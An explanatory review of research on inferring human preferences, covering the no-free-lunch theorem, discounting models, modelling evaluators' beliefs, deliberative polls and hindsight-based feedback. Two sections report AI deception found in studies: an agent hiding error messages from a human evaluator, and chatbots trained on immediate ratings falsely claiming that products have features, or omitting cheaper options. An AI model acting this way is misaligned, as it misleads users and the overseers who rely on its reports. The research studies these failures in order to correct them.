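- **The indifferent planner with zero reward**, $(p_\pi, 0)$. Ruth wants nothing and does what she does regardless. Nothing the friend does could make her better or worse off.
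- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever she did**, $(p_g, R_\pi)$. In each situation $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the act she performs and 0 to every other act, and she takes the act with the highest immediate reward. She never makes a mistake.
- **The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward**, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. Each act she performs has a reward of −1, and she always picks the worst act available. The friend should try to stop whatever she is about to do.

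They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Any pair that fits Ruth yields her policy in one short step, by running the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three useless pairs can be built from the policy in only a few lines. The indifferent planner, for example, is just "output the policy, whatever the reward". These pairs are therefore within a few lines of the simplest possible pair. The argument needs a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language that abbreviates the right answer to a single character.

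Measuring complexity differently doesn't remove the problem. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy, so a penalty for slow programs hardly affects it. Penalising complicated reward functions favours the zero reward, and penalising complicated planners favours the greedy planner.

Favouring simpler explanations also can't separate a reasonable pair from its opposite. If $(p, R)$ fits Ruth's behaviour, then so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs, so it is almost as simple. Ruth could want to skip dessert and sometimes give in to temptation, or she could want to ruin her diet and sometimes fail for the opposite reasons.

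The remaining step is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, as an informal conjecture, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones. Someone could accept everything they prove and still think that the reasonable pair is the shortest way to write down the policy. If Ruth's behaviour does come from something like a planner working on a reward function, the useless pairs would have to include that same machinery to reproduce her policy, which would make them slightly longer.

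The best argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair contains more information than the policy, because it also fixes the size of every mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this anchoring effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to count such effects as errors and get their sizes right, whereas the greedy pair counts no errors at all. If there is no short way to calculate the errors from the policy, the reasonable pair must be longer. Nobody has found a short way, which is some evidence but not a proof. Even if the conjecture is false, the choice between a reasonable pair and its opposite still depends on a few characters of code, which is a weak basis for deciding how to act on someone's behalf.

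### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

The obvious response is to make assumptions about the planner, the process that turns preferences into behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes that people may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $d$ units of time away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ sets how steep the discounting is. Someone who discounts this way may take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, yet prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30.

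This assumption narrows Ruth's case down a good deal. Say that the dessert at 8 p.m. gives her a pleasure worth 1, and skipping it gives her a benefit worth $B$ at 8 the next morning. Let $k$ be 1 per hour. At noon the dessert is 8 hours away and the benefit 20, so she resolves to skip only if

$$\frac{B}{21} > \frac{1}{9}, \quad \text{that is, } B > 2.3.$$

At 8 p.m. the dessert is immediate and the benefit is 12 hours away, so she eats only if $B/13 < 1$, or $B < 13$. Her behaviour and the assumption together place $B$ between 2.3 and 13. This is partial identification, in which data and assumptions narrow the answer to a range. A different $k$ gives a different range, but $B$ is above 1 for every positive $k$, so Ruth values skipping more than eating. If rewards instead lost the same fraction of their value to her with each hour of delay, no $B$ would lead her to make both choices, except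 by chance.

The calculation supports the temptation reading only if we assume that discounting is the mistake. If the steep weighting at 8 p.m. is part of what Ruth wants, the same numbers favour dessert. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted values as the agent's preferences. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say every method needs.

Their program calculates how probable each of many possible agents is, given a few observed choices. Some are Naive agents, who expect their later selves to weigh things as they do now, and others are Sophisticated agents, who foresee that their weighing will change. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice's choice fits a Naive agent only if she values the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by enough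 to walk past them.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program's explanations with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the traveller preferred the cafe rated several explanations of one of the two journeys. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, people had no earlier evidence of the traveller's preferences and did not know whether the traveller was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 people for a version of Alice's route and 40 for a version of Beth's. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for both the people and the program, with false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation. People therefore seem to need some independent evidence of what a person wanted before they favour temptation as an explanation.

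The third experiment is closest to Ruth's case. Fifty people saw a traveller choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that the traveller preferred the cafe, while a version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of the human judges, 54% thought the traveller preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This agreement is weak evidence because the judges were split almost evenly and the margin includes 50%. The traveller was also just a figure on a map, with no preferences to check the answer against. The experiments show that the program reasons somewhat as people do, and the authors want a better standard than human judgment for future work.

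### Assuming what the person believed

The false-label reading needs a different assumption, about what Ruth thought she was eating. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in AI training. In their examples, an AI agent installs software, and a human evaluator who sees only the log says which of two attempts was better. The agent can hide its error messages. If the evaluator takes a log without errors as a good sign, standard training rewards the agent for hiding them, because it treats her verdict as a judgment of what actually happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine what the evaluator sees, an agent that is optimal under standard training but not truly optimal must make its work look better than it is, sacrifice some actual performance to avoid looking worse than it is, or both.

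Their correction is to attribute the verdict to what the evaluator believed. If $o$ and $o'$ are the two logs and $G$ is the total reward of what happened, then

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o'])\big),$$

where the expectations use the evaluator's own beliefs, right or wrong.

Suppose Ruth thinks a carton marked "light" is 80% likely to be low in sugar and one marked "rich" is 10% likely, and that with $\beta = 1$ her choices show that she values the light carton 1.4 more than the rich one. An observer who assumes that she takes labels at face value will conclude that low sugar is worth 1.4 to her. But she thinks the light carton is only 70 percentage points more likely to be low in sugar, so low sugar must be worth $1.4/0.7 = 2$ to her. If she thought both cartons were equally likely to be low in sugar, she would rate them equally however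 much she cared about sugar, and no number of ratings would reveal how much she cared.

Lang and colleagues call what remains unknown in such cases the ambiguity, meaning every change to the rewards that would leave all the evaluator's choices the same. In one of their software examples, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases, and a system that knows her beliefs perfectly could still learn to hide errors. In a test with a simulated evaluator in four settings, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the fourth setting and in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

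They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs produce only small errors in the inferred rewards. If the observer thinks Ruth's two beliefs differ by 75 points when they differ by 70, the estimate is 1.87 instead of 2. But how small the errors in the assumed beliefs must be depends on the case. If her beliefs differed by 2 points and the observer assumed 4, the estimate would be half what it should be.

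Nobody can write down an evaluator's probability for every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as how sweet a dessert is or whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The evaluator has a reward for each feature, and her rating is the sum of these rewards, weighted by how strongly she believes each feature is present. The true value uses the same rewards, but weights them by how strongly each feature really is present. If her beliefs are varied enough that a weighted sum of believed feature lists can reproduce every real one, her ratings determine the true value of everything that could happen. Two cartons with suitably different labels can be enough, even if Ruth is never certain about either.

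The observer's list of features doesn't have to match hers exactly. A linear translation from the observer's features to hers is enough, as long as it agrees with what she believes about each thing she sees. Lang and Forré suggest building such lists from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tried it. They also point out that a trivial model with "goodness" as its only feature always works, but using it would require knowing how good everything is, which is what the observer is trying to find out. A useful model of beliefs has to be easier to obtain than the preferences one wants to infer from it, and whether AI models can supply one has to be tested.

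A more restricted problem gives a stronger result. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers single yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where a person's preferences are how she weighs one type of mistake against the other. Suppose Ruth eats a dessert whenever she thinks the chance of high sugar is below 25%. The two risks balance at 25%, so eating a sugary dessert must be three times as bad for her as missing a harmless one. If she always knew the sugar content, she would make the same choices whatever this ratio was, so her uncertainty makes her preferences easier to learn. The paper shows that uncertain decisions can reveal a person's exact trade-off even if she does not decide optimally.

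None of these results contradicts the no-free-lunch theorem, because each depends on assuming part of the planner. Lang and colleagues, for example, assume that evaluators choose well given their own beliefs, apart from random noise. If Ruth's limit is 25% at night and 5% at noon, a method like this can measure both figures, but it can't determine which one she would want her friend to use.

### Borrowing the assumptions people already use

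Nobody at Ruth's table would consider that she might hate dessert and always do what she hates. The theorem applies to people as much as to a machine, yet people agree far more often than chance about whether someone is angry, drunk or giving in to temptation. They must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong therefore argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that the problem is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He would extract the assumptions people already use and give them to the machine, without first working out which are correct in principle.

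Armstrong's example is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat it, but her opponent Bob is playing as if he has it. She calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Anyone who knew Alice would settle this by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her. But there could be an Alice who loves Bob and behaves in every situation exactly like someone who wants his money. People dismiss this Alice because she doesn't fit their idea of a human being, and Armstrong wants to use that idea as an assumption.

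A reader objected that this only moves the problem, because people's methods for reading each other are also in their heads, and behaviour identifies those methods no better than it identifies preferences. Armstrong agreed that extracting the methods is no easier than extracting preferences, but he thinks both are possible if one looks inside the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice that both call in this hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using the difference between the programs as evidence. But that difference is informative only if a variable named as an estimate of the cards really is one, and brains don't have named variables. The objector expected most neuroscientists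 to say they could not do this within ten years.

He also raised a problem that matters more for idealised preferences. People's current beliefs about someone's values can differ from what they would conclude after more thought. Suppose Ruth's friends all think she is weak-willed, but would realise after knowing her longer that she likes the ritual. A machine that relies on their current assumptions will make the same mistake.

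*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two ways the plan might turn out. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences teach the machine enough about these categories for it to learn the rest from novels, psychology papers and encyclopaedias. Without the labels, it could treat everything people have written as more behaviour to predict, and need not take any of it as true. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, has much the same form as a taste. Someone pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number, and she also pays more for chocolate that tastes better. Nothing in the form of these two facts makes one an error and the other a preference.

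Language models have since learned a great deal from such writing, and they would presumably call Ruth's case temptation, as many people would. This somewhat supports the optimistic scenario in familiar cases, but it is much weaker evidence about cases where people disagree on what counts as a mistake, because the writing on those contains no single answer to learn.

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences lie behind both but the biases differ, then any mismatch between the two is evidence about the biases. Ruth's resolution expresses approval of skipping, and her dinner is an action, so she has provided both kinds of evidence. Comparing them shows that something other than a stable preference is influencing her, and would probably reduce the number of labels a machine needs. But one still has to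 assume which of the two is less biased. On the enjoyment reading, the resolution was the mistake. Comparing choices made under two different frames similarly requires its own assumptions.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Every working method assumes something about the planner, so in practice it matters how accurate that assumption must be. Skalse and Abate (2024) work this out for the three standard models of choice in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They count an error in the model as harmless if the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

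By this standard, the assumption that people choose perfectly tolerates no errors. Boltzmann rationality tolerates only an error in the reliability parameter $\beta$, which is harmless because it just scales all the rewards by the same factor. The third model, which balances reward against keeping behaviour unpredictable, tolerates only a wrong weight on unpredictability.

All three models fail if the observer is wrong about how steeply the person discounts the future or about what her actions lead to. Suppose dessert is worth 1 to Ruth, skipping it brings a benefit a day later, and she eats it 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the dessert must be worth about 0.4 more to her than the discounted benefit, which is therefore worth about 0.6. If she halves the value of anything a day away, the full benefit is about 1.2, which is more than the dessert is worth, so she prefers to skip it. An observer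 who assumes she doesn't discount will put the full benefit at 0.6 and conclude that she prefers dessert.

Skalse and Abate prove that a model which predicts nearly the right behaviour is guaranteed to give nearly the right reward function only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour. None of the three standard models meets this condition. Under Boltzmann rationality, for example, if dessert is worth 0.02 more to Ruth than skipping it, she eats it 50.5% of the time, and if it is worth 0.02 less, she eats it 49.5% of the time. Mistaking one preference for the other does her little harm if she really is almost indifferent. But she may instead choose very erratically, in which case she could have a strong preference for dessert and still eat it only 50.5% of the time.

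The more encouraging theorem from Lang and colleagues doesn't conflict with this, because it covers errors in the evaluator's beliefs and assumes that the observer is right about how the evaluator acts on them.

Skalse and Abate's conditions must hold for every possible reward function, so a model that fails them will lead to wrong inferences about some people, but not necessarily about most. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. This is a good reason to make the models more realistic. Researchers could also learn the model from data, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) had considerable practical difficulties when they tried this.

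The no-free-lunch theorem defeats only an observer who assumes nothing about the planner. Ruth's friend does make assumptions, and behaviour can test many of them. If the friend blames a false label for Ruth's choice, showing her the sugar content will give evidence for or against that explanation. If the friend assumes that she discounts at a certain rate, offers with other delays will show whether the predictions hold. But assuming that steep discounting is a mistake and not a taste doesn't change what the friend should predict Ruth will do. However well the friend learns to predict her, they have to defend this assumption in some other way, perhaps by asking Ruth when she is neither full from lunch nor looking at the dessert.

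## Collecting judgments under better conditions

If the friend asked Ruth at a better moment, her answer would give the friend evidence that isn't available from watching her at dinner. The friend would still have to decide which moment is better, and whether the question changed Ruth's mind. But people can inspect and vary these conditions, which is harder to do with someone's mental planning process. Researchers have tried briefing people and letting them discuss an issue, showing them the consequences of a choice before they judge it, and paying them to find out what they want.

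### Briefing and discussion

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual design of a deliberative poll. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to a weekend of discussion. They send out briefing materials with arguments for and against each policy. They randomly assign participants to small groups, whose moderators try to stop anyone from dominating and to avoid steering the group towards any policy or towards agreement. The groups draw up questions for panels of experts and policymakers who disagree with each other. At the end, everyone answers the interview questions again.

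Participants answer the same questions before and after the event. To find out how much of the change in their answers is due to the event, the organisers need a control group of people who answer the same questions over the same period but don't attend. If a hot summer makes the whole country more concerned about the environment, for example, the control group's answers will shift too. The paired answers can also help to check statistical estimates of informed opinion or train models that predict considered views.

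*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) analyses a poll held near Brussels just before the 2009 European elections. The organisers invited 600 people, and the 348 who came spent three days discussing immigration and climate change in 25 groups with interpreters. The participants answered questions in April, on arrival, at the end of the event and in August. A control group of 729 people answered in April and August. All the scales in the table run from 0 to 10.

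| Attitude | Participants, April to August | Controls, April to August | Difference between the shifts | Sanders's adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 to 5.79 | 5.08 to 5.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 to 5.97 | 5.60 to 5.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Fight climate change even at the economy's expense | 5.87 to 6.32 | 5.56 to 5.80 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
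| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 to 8.26 | 7.49 to 7.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The shifts are real but modest. Comparing participants with people who stayed at home matters most for climate policy, where those at home moved more than half as far as the participants. Sanders's adjusted estimates account for each person's initial views and for traits such as age, education and party.

In April, the participants were already more favourable to immigration than the controls, as well as better educated and more interested in politics. Sanders reweighted the data to correct for gender, education and political interest, and the results hardly changed. But reweighting can't show whether people who will give up a weekend to discuss politics are also more willing to change their minds. The poll is therefore better evidence about people who accept such invitations than about everyone else.

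Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) reports much larger shifts in a poll of 175 Pennsylvania voters who met in Philadelphia in June 2025, with 502 controls. Support for defending Taiwan militarily against a Chinese invasion rose from 35% to 69%, and support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25% to 50%. Support for free tuition at public colleges fell from 60% to 46%. The share who thought ranked-choice voting too complicated to use rose from 16% to 46%, apparently because many participants had barely heard of it before. These figures are for participants only and don't subtract any change among the controls. Support for defending Taiwan is unlikely to have doubled across Pennsylvania in the same period, but the news could easily explain part of a five- or ten-point shift on some other question.

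Even when the average shift is reliable, we can infer little from it about any one person. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberation that moves everyone in parallel from deliberation that changes who agrees with whom. Suppose average support for a policy rises from 5 to 6. If everyone moved up one point, we could estimate an absent person's considered view by adding a point to her survey answer. If half the participants moved up four points and the other half moved down two, the same correction would be wrong for everyone.

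### Information or the group

If participants changed their minds because they spent three days among people who seemed to favour immigration, rather than because they learned something about it, their later answers are a poor guide to what they would prefer if informed.

Sanders tested several explanations and found none adequate. People who improved more on a six-question knowledge quiz didn't change their views in any consistent direction. Information may still have had an effect, because the same facts may make supporters of immigration more supportive and opponents more opposed, so that the effects cancel out in the average. The quiz also covered only a small part of what someone could learn in three days.

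He tested for group pressure by checking whether people moved towards the average of their own small group. He found this for only one of eight attitudes, the seriousness of immigration, and only among people who started above the average. The test is not very sensitive. The organisers had formed the groups at random, so the groups' averages probably started close together, which makes it hard to tell whether people moved towards their own group's average or the average of all participants.

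Sanders also looked at how good each group's discussion was and how useful people found the documents, the experts, the politicians and their informal conversations. He estimated 72 possible effects in all and found four that were significant, when chance alone would produce three or four.

This left Sanders suspecting that the liberal academics who tend to run these events may influence everyone there, however neutral they try to be. Participants came to feel more European and to think better of the EU, although neither was a topic of discussion. He suggested running otherwise identical events with a different ethos.

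Some later results count against the simplest version of this suspicion, that participants just absorb the views of liberal academics. In Pennsylvania, support for protecting single-family zoning rose from 46% to 61%, and Democrats' support for requiring voters to show photo identification rose from 48% to 57%. At a national poll in 2019, participants moved to the right on economic policy. The organisers could still have influenced the results in less obvious ways, such as by choosing which arguments to include in the briefing.

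List and colleagues provide indirect evidence against group pressure. If people were giving in to the group, they should agree more at the end, but across the polls agreement did not generally increase. Instead, participants' rankings increasingly reflected a shared way of ordering the options. In their example, coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner and more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. People who see the choice this way may still disagree about whether coal or wind is best, but either way they will usually put gas second. This shared ordering increased most among participants who knew most at the end, and on issues that the public had discussed little beforehand.

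That pattern looks more like learning than conformity. List and colleagues recognise that people might instead be copying politicians they like, whose rankings already have this structure. The link with knowledge makes copying a less likely explanation, but attentive people may well pick up both facts and cues from politicians.

Support for strong climate policy rose from 5.87 in April 2009 to 6.29 when participants arrived and 6.65 when they left. More than half of that rise came before the small groups met, so pressure within the groups can't explain that part. The briefing materials might, and so might the general trend that also appeared among the controls. Giving a random half of the sample the briefing and the experts but no group discussion could separate these causes far better than statistical analysis afterwards can.

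### Whether the new views last

Most of the change in the European poll remained two months later, but the evidence over a longer period is less encouraging. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed 523 voters who had met in Dallas in September 2019, along with 844 controls. They scored people's positions on 26 highly partisan proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the controls, the long-term effect on policy views seems to have vanished.

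A year later, however, the participants still differed from the controls in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute mainly to greater engagement with politics.

They don't think the reversion undermines deliberative polls as a way to consult the public, because such a poll is supposed to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, people forget the arguments and go back to their usual friends and news. This defence is reasonable if the participants' views reverted because they forgot the arguments. But the September views may instead have reflected a temporary good mood after a pleasant weekend with strangers, in which case the July answers are the better guide to what the participants want. The averages fit either explanation. Asking people in July to restate the arguments, and then reminding a random half of them, would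 help to distinguish the two. If the reminder brought back the September views, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

### Rating after the consequences

Even well-briefed people have to guess how a policy or a purchase will turn out, and they may guess badly if someone else has a stake in their guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is a basic flaw in training chatbots on immediate ratings. A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation, before its consequences have happened, is rating what she expects to come of it, and the chatbot has just influenced what she expects. Lang and colleagues studied a different problem, in which evaluators can't see everything the AI has done.

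Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish two values. The foresight value of a conversation is the utility the user expects from it, given her own beliefs afterwards. The hindsight value is the utility that a separate world model, meaning an AI model that predicts what will happen, expects her to get. In symbols,

$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

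Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $s$ is the true state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution she needs. The term $EU(s,z)$ is the utility she can expect if the world is in state $s$, given what she will now do. Her beliefs $b$ depend on what the chatbot told her, but the world model's beliefs $W$ don't, as long as nobody shows it the conversation.

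Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The product listing doesn't give the resolution, and the true chance that it is high enough is 20%. If the chatbot claims that it is, she becomes 90% confident and buys, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, she buys nothing and the value is 0. Immediate ratings therefore reward the unsupported claim. The true expected value of the purchase is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so feedback based on a perfect world model would reward the honest answer.

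An imperfect world model would usually rank the options correctly too, since any estimate below 50% is enough for that. If it put the chance at 35% instead of 20%, its value for the purchase would be −0.3, which is still worse than nothing. More importantly, the chatbot can't raise the estimate by exaggerating, so training gives it no reason to try. But an estimate of 60% would put the purchase's value at 0.2, and training would then reward a chatbot for pushing the sale. Hindsight removes the incentive to manipulate the prediction, but the prediction still has to be good enough to rank the options.

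It also matters how far ahead the evaluator can see. Liang and colleagues show that if she sees $N$ steps of consequences, what she misses can change the difference in utility between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and $\bar r - \underline r$ is the gap between the best and worst reward in a single step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a gap of 1, the limit is 9 for an evaluator who sees no later steps, about 1.1 for one who sees 20, and under 0.05 for one who sees 50. Some advice has its main effects years later, and for that a short simulation may leave out most of what matters.

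#### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The user could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see every option's price and eight features, some of them unspecified, but the user could learn these details only by asking. For each task the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them for training. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the simulated user and the world model. The simulated user talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy, and then indicated which service it preferred. It did so right after deciding under "immediate feedback", whereas under "partial hindsight" it first learned whether its purchase met its requirement.

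True utility was 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable one. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the more expensive one had a true utility of 0.77.

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility ended at −0.71. The chatbot had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. Training with partial hindsight led to lower satisfaction, 0.41, but higher true utility, 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model replaced the large one as the world model, true utility was still 0.12. This is evidence that a rough simulation can be enough, at least for questions as simple as whether a television has a certain feature.

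The researchers then had 200 people use versions of Llama-3-8B trained in the two ways. Those who bought a product found out afterwards whether it met the requirement, and could return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at once (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
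| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so their immediate ratings barely reflected the difference. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings in a setting like this one, but weaker evidence about people's own preferences, because the researchers told participants what to look for. The study shows that hindsight ratings track an assigned goal, but not how well they track a goal that someone is still working out.

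The training data came from a simulated user, so it matters whether its judgments match people's. In a separate check, the simulated user preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of only 80 or 90% could plausibly produce the same result.

Partial hindsight also has a weakness, which the researchers illustrate with a dishwasher purchase. A customer needs adjustable racks. Machines at \$950 and \$770 both have them, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only the \$950 one. She buys it, learns that it meets her requirement, and has no reason to complain. Ratings given in hindsight penalize lies that the customer discovers, but not omissions that she never learns about. Showing her the full list of products afterwards would expose this omission, but in real life nobody has a full list of everything an adviser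 could have mentioned.

Simple comparisons can also give too little weight to rare disasters. If each evaluator saw one simulated year of the customer's data sharing, with its small risk of a costly fraud, nearly all would see only the discounts and prefer sharing. The few who saw the fraud would object strongly, but each answer would count as a single vote, so the comparisons would favour sharing even though it loses money on average. Evaluators would need to see the whole range of outcomes, or say how much better or worse each one was.

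Both chatbots are tiny by current standards, so the effects may differ in size for the systems people use now. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models become more accurate. That seems plausible for outright falsehoods. But a more capable chatbot might be better at finding omissions that the simulation doesn't reveal, so better predictions alone may not be enough.

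### Paying people to learn

In the methods described so far, somebody else decides what people should learn. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, ask whether the right payments would lead people to inform themselves. Their main example is a firm that wants to know, before launching a product, how much people will value it once they're familiar with it.

Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to measure how much people would pay for a product. Each person states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys at that price. If she overstates her figure, she may pay more than the product is worth to her, and if she understates it, she may miss a bargain. She therefore does best to state honestly what she now believes the product is worth to her, but the method gives her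 little reason to find out more about it.

Camara and colleagues add a bet in which each person, before stating her own figure, predicts the average figure that the others will state and earns more the closer she gets. The researcher then averages the stated figures to get the estimate.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a new subscription is equally likely to be good (worth \$20 to people on average) or mediocre (worth \$10 on average). Each person's value is equally likely to be \$10 above or \$10 below the average. So a good subscription is worth \$30 or \$10 to a given person, and a mediocre one is worth \$20 or \$0. She could learn its value to her by testing it for a week, but that would take effort she values at \$50.

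Without the bet, she won't pay \$50 to test the product, because knowing her value improves her purchase by only about \$2 on average if the random price lies anywhere between \$0 and \$30. Everyone states \$15, and the researcher learns nothing about whether the product is good. Suppose each person also predicts the average of the others' stated values and gets a bonus, which falls by \$4 times the square of her error in dollars. If she expects the others to test the product, she expects their average to be \$20 or \$10. A guess of \$15 is off by \$5 either way and costs her 4 × 25 = \$100. If she tests the product and finds it is worth \$30 or \$10 to her, she knows it is good and predicts \$20. If it is worth \$20 or \$0, she predicts \$10. Testing is now worth the \$50 because it saves her the \$100 loss, and the average of the stated values is correct.

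#### Why the errors cancel

The researcher wants each person to learn about her own value, and paying her to learn about other people's values achieves this because her own is a clue to theirs. A person's error is the difference between the value she states and her true value. If everyone makes the same error, for instance by overlooking that the product is mediocre, the average is wrong however many people take part. But whatever affects everyone's value also affects the average that informed people state, so someone who overlooks it will lose her bet. With a large enough bonus, she therefore keeps learning until her remaining error is specific to her. Errors of that kind cancel out. If they are typically about \$10 and unrelated to each other, the average of 100 people is typically off by \$1, and that of 10,000 people by 10 cents.

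When people's values have nothing in common, the bet gives nobody a reason to learn, but the average can be right without anyone learning. If all each person knows is that the average is certain to be \$15, they all state \$15, and the average of their answers is right.

The method's weakness is that she tests the product only if she expects others to. If she thinks they will all state \$15 without testing it, she can skip the test too, predict \$15 and collect the full bonus. Everyone behaving this way is also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing her behaviour alone. Camara and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true average in at least one equilibrium as the sample grows. In every equilibrium, its estimate is at least as good as the best guess someone could make from what people knew at the start. They also show that giving people a little free information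 can sometimes remove the equilibrium in which nobody tests the product.

The weaker guarantee is still worth having, because the ordinary method can fail to provide even that. Suppose half of all people would value a product at \$30 and half at \$0, so the true average is always \$15. A free demonstration is equally likely to show people accurately whether they would like the product or to impress everybody, and they can't tell which kind they saw. Someone who liked the demonstration has a two-in-three chance of really liking the product, so she states \$20. If the demonstration impressed everybody, the average is \$20. If it was accurate, half of them state \$0 and the average is \$10. Either way the average is off by \$5, so the researcher would have done better to guess \$15 without asking anyone. With the bet, this error can't last, because anyone who liked the demonstration but then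 tests the product and dislikes it knows that the demonstration must have impressed everybody, and can use this to predict the average.

#### What no payment scheme can guarantee

The method recovers an average, but Camara and colleagues prove that many other quantities cannot be recovered. For example, one product might be worth \$15 to everyone, and another might be worth \$30 to half of them and nothing to the rest. People know which kind of product it is, but for the second kind they don't know which half they are in. If nobody investigates, they all state \$15 in both cases. Yet if they knew what each product was worth to them, nobody would want the first at a price of \$20, and half would want the second. Betting doesn't help, because one person's value gives no information about anybody else's.

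If the researcher asks people directly which kind of product it is and fines them for disagreeing with each other, they could all avoid the fine by giving the same wrong answer. The theorem covers every such scheme, even with unlimited money and participants. If the best estimate for a population split evenly between two values differs from the best estimate for a population in which everyone has the midpoint value, no scheme can guarantee doing as well as the best initial guess in every equilibrium. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee when estimating the share of people who would buy at a given price, or the price that would bring in the most revenue. It doesn't rule out schemes that succeed when people happen to settle on a good equilibrium.

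This matters for the data box because the company would probably like to know what proportion of informed customers would refuse to share their data. The theorem applies because this is a proportion, not an average. One way around the theorem is to assume that everyone who has a preference holds it equally strongly. If each informed customer counts as 1 for sharing or −1 against, an average of 0.2 means 60% are in favour. Camara and colleagues use this assumption to design a vote in which a random panel first bets on the result and then votes. The bets reward accuracy, and nobody can buy votes. But if people care to different degrees, the assumption is normative, since it gives a mild liking for discounts the same weight as a fear of being tracked.

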